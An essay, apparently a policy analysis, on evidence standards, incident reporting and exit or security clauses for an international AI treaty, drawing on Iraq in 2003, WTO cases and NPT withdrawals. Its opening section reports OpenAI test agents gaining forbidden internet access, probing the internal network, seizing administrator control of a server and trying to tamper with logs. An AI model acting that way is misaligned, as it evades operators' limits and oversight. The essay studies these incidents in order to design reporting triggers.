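California's reporting law didn't help. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of its four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm. The fourth is deception of the developer, and they thought it unclear whether the break-in met all its conditions. Mission Local reported that a state official told a hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold". Greenblatt's account of agents trying to tamper with logs, which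 bears directly on deception, came out more than two weeks after the hearing. Like the pandemic bonds, the law requires several conditions to hold at once, and the developer may have to investigate for weeks before it knows whether they do. Illinois and New York define reportable incidents the same way.

Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of events that reveal something new about the risk, including security failures that hurt nobody. OpenAI had several of these. In late May, a team inside the company saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool flagged agents probing the internal network, and the staff on duty advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the software server. It took the server offline and made repairs. Testing resumed on 7 July,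 and agents were back on the internet the next day.

A drafter could therefore add an indicator to the list: *an AI system has gained access that its operator had denied it*. OpenAI could have reported this in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in. The indicator doesn't require anyone to wait for deaths or decide what the model intended. But agents may do this often in training, so many reports would concern trivial cases. One report should therefore lead to no more than a short halt and a visit from inspectors. Gaining administrator control of a server is rarer and more serious, and a trigger based on it would still have been met six days before the attack.

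Outsiders could not have seen either event. They would have had to rely on OpenAI to report it, an employee to come forward, or inspectors with access to the company's security alerts.

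## Iraq in 2003 and the rules of evidence it suggests

The declaring body learns of every indicator through somebody's report, such as an analyst's reading of a photograph or a defector's story. A drafter therefore has to decide how much proof a declaration needs and who may examine that proof. Under the MIRI draft's "credible evidence" standard, the attacking state decides both for itself.

American and British leaders invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that it had ended years before. They thought their evidence was credible. Official inquiries in both countries later went through the files, so readers can trace particular claims from the original source to the public speech.

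### From an estimate to an invasion

Iraq had given other governments good reason to suspect it. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors uncovered a nuclear weapons programme far larger than Western agencies had thought, and Iraq denied having made biological weapons until 1995. The inspectors left in 1998. For the next four years the CIA had almost no sources of its own inside the country.

In September 2002 US senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, the US intelligence agencies' most authoritative joint assessment. The agencies wrote it in about three weeks. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a bomb within the decade if left alone. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. It saw no compelling case that Iraq had a comprehensive nuclear programme, and called reports that Iraq was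 seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious".

The nuclear judgment depended mainly on aluminium tubes. Iraq had tried to buy up to 60,000 of them, and the CIA thought they were for centrifuges that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which employed the government's centrifuge experts, thought they were probably casings for artillery rockets. The tubes had the same diameter as an 81-millimetre rocket that Iraq already made. But the Army's specialists in conventional weapons wrongly advised that the tubes were poorly suited to rockets, and most agencies sided with the CIA.

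On 4 October the agencies released a short public version of the classified estimate. They cut many phrases such as "we judge", turning estimates into statements of fact, and didn't name the agencies that disagreed. Congress voted to authorise war a week later. Members could have read the dissents in the classified version, but by most accounts few did.

Much of the evidence on biological weapons came from one man, an Iraqi engineer in Germany code-named Curveball. He told German intelligence that he had worked on truck-mounted laboratories for making germ weapons. The Germans passed on about a hundred reports of what he said but didn't let the CIA question him. The US Defense Department's human intelligence service circulated the reports without trying to check them. CIA officers first interviewed him in 2004, and the agency then withdrew his reports. In 2011 he told the *Guardian* that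 he had made the story up.

The uranium claim drew on forged papers as well as other intelligence. In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome documents that appeared to record a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. A State Department analyst soon suspected a forgery. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) asked Washington for its evidence in December and received the documents on 4 February 2003, a week after President Bush told Congress that Britain had learned of Iraqi attempts to buy uranium in Africa. One letter carried the signature of a foreign minister who had left office more than a decade before its date.

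On 5 February Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the American case to the UN Security Council, promising "facts and conclusions based on solid intelligence". He left out the Niger claim and admitted that experts disagreed about the tubes. He cited four sources for the mobile laboratories, including Curveball and a defector whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled a fabricator nine months earlier.

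UN inspectors had been back in Iraq since November. Hans Blix's teams carried out more than 700 inspections for chemical and biological weapons and missiles. They found some empty chemical warheads and a type of missile that exceeded the permitted range. Iraq began to destroy the missiles. A few days after Powell's speech, inspectors visited a site that Curveball had described and found a wall across the route he had said trucks took.

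Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council on 7 March that three months of inspections had produced no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. He also said that the Niger documents were not authentic and that he had found no sign that the tubes were for anything but rockets. Blix asked for months more, not years. The UN withdrew the inspectors on 18 March, and the invasion began two days later.

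The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people, then searched the country for over a year. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its hidden chemical stockpile in 1991, and had given up its biological programme in the mid-1990s. It found no mobile germ laboratories. Saddam Hussein had hoped to resume some of this work once sanctions ended, and had kept his neighbours unsure whether Iraq still had such weapons, partly to deter Iran.

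### Error, exaggeration and invention

Some of the people involved made honest mistakes, some exaggerated and some lied. A rule that catches one of these failures may miss the others.

Analysts who misread the tubes, or who treated gaps in Iraq's records as evidence of hidden weapons, were mostly making honest errors. Iraq had destroyed much of its stockpile in secret, so it couldn't prove what had happened to the weapons. Blix told the Security Council in February that about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for, and added, "One must not jump to the conclusion that they exist." Anyone who finds a gap in a chip register should be equally careful.

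Officials exaggerated when they presented uncertain findings as settled. Tony Blair wrote in the foreword to a British government dossier in September 2002 that intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. The dossier also claimed that Iraq could use such weapons within 45 minutes of an order. It didn't explain that the claim concerned battlefield munitions, so readers could easily imagine missiles aimed at distant cities.

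Curveball and the forger of the Niger documents invented their evidence, and a British source on chemical weapons apparently did too. His description of glass containers resembled a scene in the film *The Rock*, and by February 2003 Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, had concluded that he was lying. MI6 didn't formally withdraw his reports until July, four months after the invasion.

Checking sources would have exposed much of the fabricated intelligence, and publishing the dissents would have made exaggeration harder. The aluminum tubes are a harder case because the estimate already included the right answer, but the agencies that knew less about centrifuges outnumbered the one that knew most. A declaring body that counts how many agencies agree could repeat that mistake.

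### What the inquiries concluded

| Inquiry | Main conclusions | What it did not settle |
|---|---|---|
| US Senate Intelligence Committee, July 2004 | The evidence did not support most of the estimate's main judgments; no evidence that officials pressured analysts to change them | How officials used the intelligence, which it left for later |
| Butler review, Britain, July 2004 | Several important sources were unreliable; the dossier went to the "outer limits" of the intelligence; nobody distorted it deliberately | Whether going to war was right |
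| Robb-Silberman commission, US, March 2005 | The agencies were "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments; no political pressure changed those judgments | How officials used the intelligence, which it had no authority to examine |
| US Senate Intelligence Committee, June 2008 | Officials' claims about weapons mostly matched the flawed intelligence but hid disagreements; claims of a partnership with al-Qaeda did not match it | What officials privately believed |
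| Chilcot inquiry, Britain, July 2016 | Leaders presented the threat with unjustified certainty; war was not yet a last resort | Whether the war was legal |

The main dispute is over political pressure. The 2004 committee's report was unanimous, but three Democratic members added that analysts had worked under intense pressure. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) took the October 2002 estimate's large shift from earlier assessments as a sign, though not proof, that policymakers' views had unduly influenced the agencies. Robb and Silberman found no distortion, but accepted that the atmosphere had discouraged scepticism. These positions are closer than they look, because an analyst can lean towards the answer her superiors expect without anyone ordering her to, and an inquiry that asks witnesses whether anyone pressured them will probably miss this.

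The inquiries that cleared officials of pressuring analysts hadn't examined how the officials then used the analysis. The Senate committee took four more years to examine this and split largely along party lines. It found that some false public statements had no basis in the agencies' judgments, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*. A Heritage Foundation commentary pointed out that the committee's 2004 report also didn't cover how well the committee itself had supervised the agencies before the war.

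The investigators also disagreed about uranium. Butler called the British claim well-founded because Britain had other intelligence, about a visit Iraqi officials made to Niger in 1999. The Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had sought foreign uranium after 1991.

### Inspectors whom nobody had to obey

By March 2003 the inspectors had contradicted the claim about aluminum tubes, the Niger documents and part of Curveball's story. In most intelligence disputes, nobody independent can visit the sites. Inspectors could in Iraq, but there was no rule for what should follow from their findings.

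Security Council Resolution 1441 sent inspectors back to Iraq, gave the country a "final opportunity" to disarm, and told the inspectors to report any obstruction. The Council would then meet to consider the situation. The resolution didn't specify who would decide that Iraq had failed, or whether states had to wait for that decision, and in practice each government decided for itself. The United States maintained that it could act without a Council decision. In Britain, the attorney general wanted confirmation that Iraq had committed further breaches, and Blair gave it on 15 March. The Chilcot inquiry found it unclear on what basis Blair had reached that view.

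There were serious arguments against waiting. Inspectors had missed Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991, and Blix himself suspected that Iraq still had banned weapons. And Iraq was cooperating mainly because of the army on its border, which couldn't stay there indefinitely.

Even so, each month of fruitless searching should have lowered confidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful judge in November 2002 put the chance of an active weapons programme at 80 percent, and that inspectors had a 60 percent chance of finding one in any three months. After three months without a find, the chance would be:

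(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2) ≈ 62%

After six months the probability would be about 39 percent. The impartial declarer in the earlier model acted only above 40 percent, so she would have acted in March but not in June. If inspectors were much worse at finding hidden programmes, she would have learned less by waiting.

### Rules for an AI emergency

The declaring body should see the original reports and photographs as well as the summary, and its staff should be able to question the people who supplied them. American analysts had a hundred reports from Curveball and no way to ask him about the wall. Access alone isn't enough. When Powell played intercepted conversations and showed satellite photographs to the Security Council, its members had no means of testing his interpretation. Blix told them nine days later that the truck movements in one set of pictures could have been routine.

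*No finding that permits an override or the use of force should depend on a single source.* The declaring body has to trace each report to its origin, because a hundred reports from one engineer still count as one source. An agency that loses faith in a source must immediately tell everyone who relied on that source. Requiring a second source will sometimes block a real alarm, because an engineer inside a secret AI laboratory may be the only person able to expose it. Her word alone should therefore be enough for an inspection.

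*Dissents* should appear alongside the finding, with the name of each dissenting agency and its reasons. In the example of the two countries, the president would have to publish her own energy department's view that the undeclared site was an aluminium smelter. The drawbacks are that her rival would quote the dissent and her agencies might settle their differences privately to avoid embarrassment. The rule would still have helped in October 2002, when Congress was about to vote and the public couldn't see who disagreed.

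Where time allows, *inspection should come before action*. Resolution 1441 provided for inspections but didn't require states to wait for the results before acting. A crisis clause could forbid an override until inspectors have reported or the accused state has refused them entry, with a deadline so that neither side can stall. If inspectors find nothing and the declaring body still wants to go ahead, it should have to answer their report point by point, for example by showing that they searched the wrong building.

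*A later audit* should cover both the intelligence and the officials who used it, since the American inquiries examined the two separately. It also needs a deadline, because the Chilcot inquiry reported thirteen years after the invasion. Finally, it needs consequences. George Tenet, who ran the CIA before the war, received the Presidential Medal of Freedom in December 2004. John Scarlett, who chaired the committee behind Britain's assessments, became head of MI6 in August 2004 with the Butler review's explicit support. Whether or not either man acted in good faith, a state considering a false alarm under an AI settlement would look at that record and expect no penalty. An audit could decide whether a state forfeits its deposit or loses the right to request emergency powers for some years.

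These rules might not have prevented the war, because the Bush administration had other reasons for wanting to remove Saddam Hussein and no institution could have stopped it. But the rules would have excluded the Niger documents and most of the case for mobile laboratories, and left the aluminum tubes in open dispute. Weakening the case in this way matters more under a treaty that gives somebody the authority to refuse a crisis declaration. Whether anybody has that authority depends on the design of the declaring body.

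### Evidence that a government will not show

The obvious objection is that intelligence agencies can't reveal their sources to foreigners. If they disclose how they learned of a secret data centre, the rival may arrest a spy or encrypt a channel, and the next secret project will go undetected. Secrecy can also be justified when the evidence itself is dangerous.

The disclosure of cryptographic weaknesses in December 2026 is an example. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and exact timelines.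 They consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. According to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, the labs haven't cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power, and one fear among intelligence officials is that China could steal the work.

On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). This confirmation was less independent than it looked, because his agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. He wouldn't identify the algorithms, and he referred questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret to the NSA.

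Britain was therefore not a second source, though its experts may have checked the method themselves. A cryptographer who has the method can check the mathematics without trusting whoever supplied it, whereas nobody could check Curveball's story by rereading it. Britain's confirmation is strong evidence that the weakness exists if its experts worked through the method, but adds very little if they saw only the American conclusions. The public doesn't know which happened. Britain is also one of America's closest intelligence allies, and in 2002 its agencies agreed with Washington about Iraq's mobile laboratories partly because they too had Curveball's reports.

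Other endorsements have the same problem. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, called the discovery "a big deal" in a post quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), but he was relying on a briefing and couldn't share all the details. Two rival companies found weaknesses separately, which is better evidence than any of these endorsements, though the companies haven't said whether they found the same ones.

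This much checking is enough for the NSA's request that operators of sensitive networks speed up a move to newer cryptography that they needed to make anyway, but it would be far too little for an override. If the NSA had cited the same secret finding as grounds for American laboratories to leave a development pause, China would have had only the word of the United States, two American companies and an American ally.

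Researchers can sometimes prove such a claim without giving away the method. When Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, anyone could run the code against a weakened version and check that it recovered the secret keys, as *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains. A company that wanted to keep its code secret could instead break keys chosen by outsiders. This works only for a complete attack that runs in a reasonable time. A method that only somewhat reduces the computation an attack needs is much harder to demonstrate.

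A *zero-knowledge proof*, a more general method, is a mathematical procedure that convinces someone a claim is true without revealing why. Google used one in March 2026 to show that it had a quantum algorithm for breaking a common form of encryption with about a twentieth of the qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, that experts had thought necessary. Bischoff reports in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that outside researchers found the first version could also "prove" false claims, including that the algorithm could run without a type of operation it requires. Google corrected the flaw in April, but its algorithm stayed secret for only a few days. *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) reports that others took two months to reproduce and improve on the work. On either account, the secrecy was brief, and the proof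 itself needed independent checking.

No such proof can show that a warehouse contains a secret AI project. The accuser can instead give inspectors the location without saying whether it came from a satellite, a spy or an intercepted call. A rival might still guess the source if very few people knew about the site. Governments shared locations this way in Iraq. Blix later said that inspectors had found something at only three of the sites that intelligence agencies had named, and none of it was a weapon of mass destruction.

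If a location isn't enough, a small panel with security clearance from several countries could read the evidence in a closed room. The accuser would also deposit a sealed copy on the day of the accusation, so that the evidence couldn't be strengthened before the audit. Some governments will refuse even this, and occasionally they will be right that sharing the evidence is dangerous. They should still be able to ask for an inspection, but not to resume training on the basis of evidence that nobody outside their own government has examined.

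## Treaty clauses that let a state judge its own emergency

Rules of evidence restrain a state only if it has to use the crisis clause. The president in the earlier example could avoid them by invoking another article that lets her decide for herself whether to obey the pause or leave the treaty. After settling the trigger and the rules of evidence, a drafter should therefore check the rest of the treaty for articles that let a state bypass both.

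The usual ways out of a treaty duty are a supreme-interest withdrawal clause and a *security exception*, which lets a state disregard one duty while staying in the treaty. Most case law on security exceptions comes from trade disputes.

### "Which it considers necessary"

Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, lets a government take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must also relate to nuclear materials or to arms and military supplies, or be "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

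Lawyers disagree about whether the words "it considers" apply to the whole sentence or only to what is necessary. Under the first reading, a government's own belief that it has an emergency is enough. Under the second, someone else can check whether there is a war.

For seventy years, governments mostly avoided testing whether Article XXI of the GATT lets a state judge its own emergency. When a Dutch delegate complained during the original negotiations that the wording was vague, the Norwegian chairman replied that only the "atmosphere" inside the new trade organisation would prevent abuse. In the 1980s Nicaragua challenged a US trade embargo, but the terms of reference barred the panel from examining whether Article XXI applied. *Self-judgment in international law* (Eichberger, 2024) describes the period from 1945 to the 2000s as largely one of avoidance.

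It ended with a complaint that Ukraine brought in 2016 to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the GATT. Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory, and argued that Article XXI was "totally self-judging", so the panel had no jurisdiction. In April 2019 the panel disagreed and divided up the clause:

| Question | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Is there a war or other emergency in international relations? | The panel |
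| Did the state act during it? | The panel |
| What are the state's essential security interests? | The state, in good faith |
| Could the action plausibly protect those interests? | The panel, using a minimal test |
| Was the action necessary? | The state |

Russia still won, because the panel found that its relations with Ukraine since 2014 amounted to an emergency and that the restrictions were plausibly connected to that emergency. The panel also considered it irrelevant who had caused the emergency, although Russia had annexed Crimea. An AI agreement should not copy that part, because a government could then provoke a rival into breaking off inspections and cite the breakdown as its reason to resume training. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties has a better rule, which bars a state from relying on a fundamental change of circumstances that resulted from its own breach of a duty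 to another party.

A second case showed that a government can fail even the minimal test. Saudi Arabia had cut relations with Qatar, and a pirate broadcaster was copying a Qatari company's programmes. The panel accepted that there was an emergency and that it could explain why Saudi Arabia kept the company from hiring Saudi lawyers. But prosecuting the pirates would not have required anyone to deal with Qataris, so the refusal to prosecute had no plausible connection with the emergency.

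For an AI treaty, the panel's division of the clause is a good starting point. The president could decide that resuming training was necessary, but someone else would decide whether the listed event, such as a gap in the rival's chip register, had happened. One paragraph of Article XXI would undo this division by letting a government withhold any information whose disclosure it considers contrary to its security. The president could then claim the exception without disclosing her evidence. A drafter should leave that paragraph out, or bar a state that withholds its evidence from using the exception.

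### The steel tariffs

In March 2018 President Trump imposed tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium, citing national security. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey complained to the WTO. The United States told the panels that Article XXI(b) was a single clause, so "it considers" also covered the three descriptions. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* (Kho, McNamara and colleagues, 2023) explains why the panels rejected this. The descriptions are separate items in a list, each completing the sentence in a different way, and they would limit nothing if a government could decide for itself that one of them applied. In December 2022 the panels ruled that global excess steel capacity, the problem behind the tariffs, was not an emergency in international relations.

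The rulings had no effect. The United States appealed in January 2023 to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members because the United States had blocked new appointments. Lawyers call this an appeal "into the void", since the case can't end and the ruling never becomes binding. Saudi Arabia had also appealed into the void.

The United States holds that no panel can review a government's use of the exception. Kho and colleagues found it largely alone in this view, and reported in November 2023 that it would not support reform of the WTO's courts until other members conceded. The United States has also taken this position in a dispute about AI hardware, after China complained in December 2022 about US export controls on advanced chips. It doubled the steel tariffs to 50 percent in June 2025 and repeated its view of the exception in a paper on WTO reform that December. The disagreement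 appears unresolved as of December 2026.

Kho and colleagues argue that the American reading is wrong, and that other governments will copy it until the exception covers any measure they want to protect. Even if they are right about the law, the complainants gained little from winning, because the losing government had already disabled the court. An AI agreement could guard against this by making the exception depend on review, so that a state would lose the exception if it blocked appointments and left no reviewer available.

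### What good faith requires

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, first ruled on a similar exception in 1986. The United States had relied on a treaty with Nicaragua that allowed measures "necessary" for essential security. The Court pointed out that this treaty, unlike the GATT, didn't refer to what a party *considers* necessary, so the Court could decide for itself whether the measures were necessary. Schill and Briese (2009), in *If the State Considers*, conclude that no clause should be presumed self-judging unless its words make this clear. A drafter can therefore narrow the exception considerably by leaving out the words "it considers", provided a court has jurisdiction.

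The ICJ ruled on the stronger wording in *Djibouti v. France* in 2008. Djibouti had asked France for its investigation file on a French judge who died in 1995 while working in Djibouti. The investigation had found connections to senior Djiboutian officials. Djibouti made the request under a treaty on assistance in criminal cases, which let a state refuse if it "considers" that helping would harm its security or other essential interests. France refused and argued that this was for France alone to decide. The Court held that France had very considerable discretion but had to use it in good faith, and that the Court could review whether it had done so.

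France passed that test. But the treaty also required France to give reasons for any refusal, and the Court held that France had broken this duty by giving Djibouti none. A court can easily enforce a duty to give reasons because it doesn't have to second-guess the state's judgment about security.

Some governments have since tried to prevent courts from reviewing these decisions at all. A footnote in the 2006 trade agreement between the United States and Peru provides that if a party invokes the security exception, the tribunal "shall find that the exception applies". India has added annexes to its investment treaties that make such decisions "non-justiciable", meaning that no tribunal may review them. Reviewers of a draft AI treaty should check its footnotes and annexes for similar wording.

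For Joyner, in *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?*, good faith means sincerity and the absence of pretext, while the WTO panels looked mainly for a plausible connection between the measure and the danger. A president who honestly misread a satellite photograph would pass both tests, as would most of the analysts who misjudged Iraq's aluminium tubes. Good-faith review can catch a flimsy excuse but does little about honest error, so somebody also has to check the underlying event.

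### Leaving for supreme interests

Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets a party leave if it "decides that extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty ...". The party must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice, with a statement of the events. Finke mistakenly gives the notice period as six months.

The phrase "extraordinary events" in the withdrawal clause of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came from the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests above ground. Bunn and Timerbaev, who helped negotiate the NPT for the United States and the Soviet Union, recall in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2005) that the first British and American draft of the test ban was much more specific. It let a party leave if another party broke the treaty, or if a country outside the treaty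 carried out tests that might endanger the party's security. A party could also call a conference to assess the situation. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, wanted nothing that hinted at China, which was about to test a bomb and never signed the treaty. To avoid offending China, the negotiators replaced the observable trigger with "extraordinary events".

States have since used clauses of this kind several times, and Russia suspended one treaty without any clause that allowed it.

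| Treaty | Who left or suspended | Main reason given | Notice | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | North Korea, 1993 and 2003 | A military exercise and biased inspectors | 89 days, then one day | First nuclear test in October 2006 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | United States, 2001–2002 | Missile threats from terrorists and hostile states | Six months | Russia objected little, but abandoned another arms treaty |
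| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | United States, 2019 | A Russian missile that broke the treaty | Six months | The United States tested a banned type of missile 16 days after leaving |
| New START | Russia, 2023 (suspension) | US hostility over Ukraine | None | Inspections did not resume; the treaty expired in February 2026 |

North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in March 1993, after international inspectors concluded that it had probably made more plutonium than it had declared and asked to see other sites. It suspended the notice a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, and negotiated with the United States. In January 2003 it revived the notice and claimed that only one day of the notice period remained. The treaty doesn't address whether a state can suspend a notice and resume it a decade later. An AI treaty could settle this with one sentence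 stating that a suspended notice lapses and any new notice must run for the full period.

Bunn and Timerbaev think North Korea's reasons failed the treaty's test, because the United States and South Korea had held such exercises many times, and neither the exercise nor the alleged bias concerned the spread of nuclear weapons. They add that the NPT's drafters required notice to the Security Council so that the Council could respond. Bunn and Rhinelander, in *NPT Withdrawal*, argue that the Council could even prohibit an exit that threatened peace. Joyner instead reads the same article as letting each state decide for itself whether its reasons are good enough. He argues that others may criticise that decision but not overrule it, and that defective notice doesn't cancel an exit. On his reading, North Korea had left the treaty by April 2003 at the latest.

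The dispute made little practical difference. In 1993 China opposed a binding demand, and the Security Council only called on North Korea to admit inspectors. In 2003 China again preferred negotiations, and the Council did nothing. It demanded that North Korea reverse its withdrawal in October 2006, days after the first nuclear test, and North Korea refused.

The United States also gave a thin justification for leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. President Bush said publicly that the 1972 treaty hindered defences against terrorists and rogue states. Joyner notes that Bush cited no particular extraordinary event, although the formal note to Russia was somewhat more specific about states acquiring missiles and weapons of mass destruction. Ahlström, in *Withdrawal from arms control treaties*, compares the American and North Korean exits and finds neither set of reasons persuasive. The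 requirement to give reasons did not restrain either government, and in his judgment neither suffered any consequences. He was writing before the UN imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006.

### Suspending without a clause

The INF Treaty banned American and Russian land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It is the closest of these cases to the president's, because one party accused the other of secretly cheating. The United States had complained for years about a Russian missile. Its NATO allies supported the accusation, and Russia denied it. On 2 February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal and suspended its own obligations the same day.

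The suspension relied on a general rule of treaty law that lets one party suspend or end a treaty if the other commits a material breach. The president could invoke this rule as soon as she accused her rival, and the crisis clause would then have no effect. But a treaty's own provisions on breaches override the rule, so a drafter can make the crisis clause the only lawful response to a suspected violation of the pause.

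Russia suspended New START even though the treaty contained no right to suspend, only a right to withdraw on three months' notice. The treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Johnson's *Sealing Pandora's Box* explains that Russia relied partly on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, the rule on changed circumstances, and that the United States rejected the argument. Russia promised to respect the limits but took no part in verification. The United States then withheld its own data and barred Russian inspectors, and reported that it could no longer verify the Russian warhead count.

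Russia kept the limits but dropped the verification. If a state did this during an AI pause, nobody could tell whether the training limit still held, so a crisis clause should never let a state suspend inspections. A state that exceeds the limit in an emergency should have to admit more inspectors than before.

### Exits and threats in 2025 and 2026

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines between December 2025 and February 2026, citing the threat from Russia, which never joined. Their exits resemble the case that worries Finke, in which members can no longer accept limits that don't bind an outsider. Mines can be made quickly, so these states could wait for the danger to grow before leaving. A government that feared an outsider's AI project would have less time to wait.

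Iran has so far only threatened to leave the NPT. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, after the June 2025 strikes on its nuclear sites (Mukhatzhanova 2026, *War in the Middle East*). By late March, legislation to withdraw was before parliament, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT*. In September, Iran's top security official told Al Jazeera that the decision would depend on US behaviour (reported in Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior*, 2026). On 23 November, the foreign ministry confirmed that Iran remained a party and had not decided to leave, according to Sputnik's *伊朗外交部：伊朗目前仍是《不扩散核武器条约》缔约国，尚未决定退出* (2026).

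Iran's case for leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty would be much stronger than North Korea's. Attacks on nuclear sites plainly relate to the treaty's subject matter, and one of the attackers is a party to it. An AI agreement that allows its members to bomb data centres would create the same problem, since a strike on a member would give that state strong grounds to withdraw. Iran has also used the threat of withdrawal as a bargaining tool for months, without giving notice or stating its reasons to the Security Council. A charge for invoking a clause would not discourage such threats, because it would apply only when a state invoked the clause.

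### A loophole or the price of joining

Critics argue that a duty isn't worth much if the state bound by it can decide when it stops applying. Schill and Briese call self-judging clauses "the Achilles' heel of international law", a phrase other lawyers had used about national security. Ahlström worries that each exit without consequences makes the next one easier. *Interpreting the Withdrawal Clause in Arms Control Treaties* quotes the lawyer Egon Schwelb, who accepted that states interpret these clauses for themselves but thought the parties could never have intended an "unfettered right" to leave.

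Defenders of exit clauses reply that there would be no treaty without them. The American negotiators of the test ban needed a right to withdraw because senators might otherwise have refused to ratify it. Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau made the general case in a 2010 study, which treats exit terms as something states bargain over before they join. In their survey, which Finke used to judge his four months, at least seven in ten agreements required longer notice than the NPT does.

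The NPT's record supports the defenders of such clauses. The treaty has about 190 parties, and in more than fifty years only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. Gromyko thought that a state could escape any obligation that threatened its supreme interests, whether or not the treaty said so. If governments believe this, leaving out the clause mainly removes the duty to give notice.

But a weak clause was workable in the NPT partly because a state that leaves the treaty doesn't immediately have a bomb. North Korea's first test came more than three and a half years after its exit. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips could exceed the MIRI limit in under three hours. Training a dangerous model would take longer, perhaps weeks or months, but the other parties would still have far less time to respond than the NPT's parties had with North Korea.

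The defenders' argument is also about withdrawal and doesn't justify a security exception. A state that wants to train above the limit in an emergency can use the crisis clause, so an exception modelled on Article XXI would only let it avoid the trigger. An AI treaty should therefore keep a right to withdraw but apply no self-judging exception to the training limit.

### Narrowing the exit

Requiring *stated reasons* is the mildest restriction, and it has worked poorly under the NPT. It would be more useful if the treaty listed the events that can justify withdrawal, as the 1962 draft of the test ban did. An AI treaty could list a verified breach by another member, a non-member having enough chips to exceed the treaty's limit, and an armed attack on the withdrawing state. The state would still judge whether its supreme interests were in danger, but others could check whether the event had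 occurred.

*Longer notice* has a precedent in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped the size of warships and let a state withdraw on two years' notice without giving reasons. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty stopped binding it at the end of 1936. The notice period delayed construction, but Japan's navy used it to design the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the permitted size, which it started building in November 1937. A laboratory could also prepare during the twelve months' notice in the MIRI draft or the four months in Finke's, unless inspectors stayed and the chips were out of its reach.

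The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons requires twelve months' notice to withdraw, and a state that is at war when the notice ends remains bound until the war is over. No nuclear-armed state has joined, so nobody has tested the rule in that treaty. The mine-ban treaty has a similar rule. Ukraine could not complete a withdrawal in 2025 while Russia was attacking it, so it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty instead. Other parties objected that the treaty doesn't allow suspension. A ban on leaving in wartime holds a state to its promise when it most wants to break it, and can seem very unfair to the victim of an invasion.

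An AI treaty might do better to bar a state from leaving while an inspection or complaint against it is pending. Germany suggested a similar rule for the NPT in 2004, which would have stopped a state in breach from withdrawing. Such a rule would have covered North Korea, which announced its exit just as inspectors were asking to see more. The bar would need a deadline, or a rival could trap a state in the treaty by filing one complaint after another.

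*Duties that survive exit* have a stronger record. The Philippines left the International Criminal Court in March 2019, but the court kept jurisdiction over crimes committed while the country was a member. In March 2025 Philippine police arrested former president Rodrigo Duterte on the court's warrant and sent him to The Hague. This worked because a new government was willing to hand him over. For nuclear materials, the European Union proposed in 2005 that whatever a state had developed for peaceful purposes under the NPT should stay under inspection after the state left. The Security Council affirmed in 2009 that a departing state remains responsible for earlier violations. Hussaini reported in *Iran bound by non-proliferation treaty even if it exits, veteran expert says* (2025) that a leading proliferation expert thinks leaving the NPT would not free Iran from its international obligations.

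It is less clear what a departing state could be made to give back. France wanted such states to return the nuclear materials and technology they had acquired as members. Bunn and Rhinelander doubt that this would have taken much from North Korea, which had copied its reactor from a published British design and probably mined most of its own uranium. AI knowledge poses the same problem, since engineers can't return a training method. Chips are easier to recover. Few countries can make advanced ones, so a supplier could sell them on condition that inspectors keep access to them, or that the buyer returns them if it leaves the agreement.

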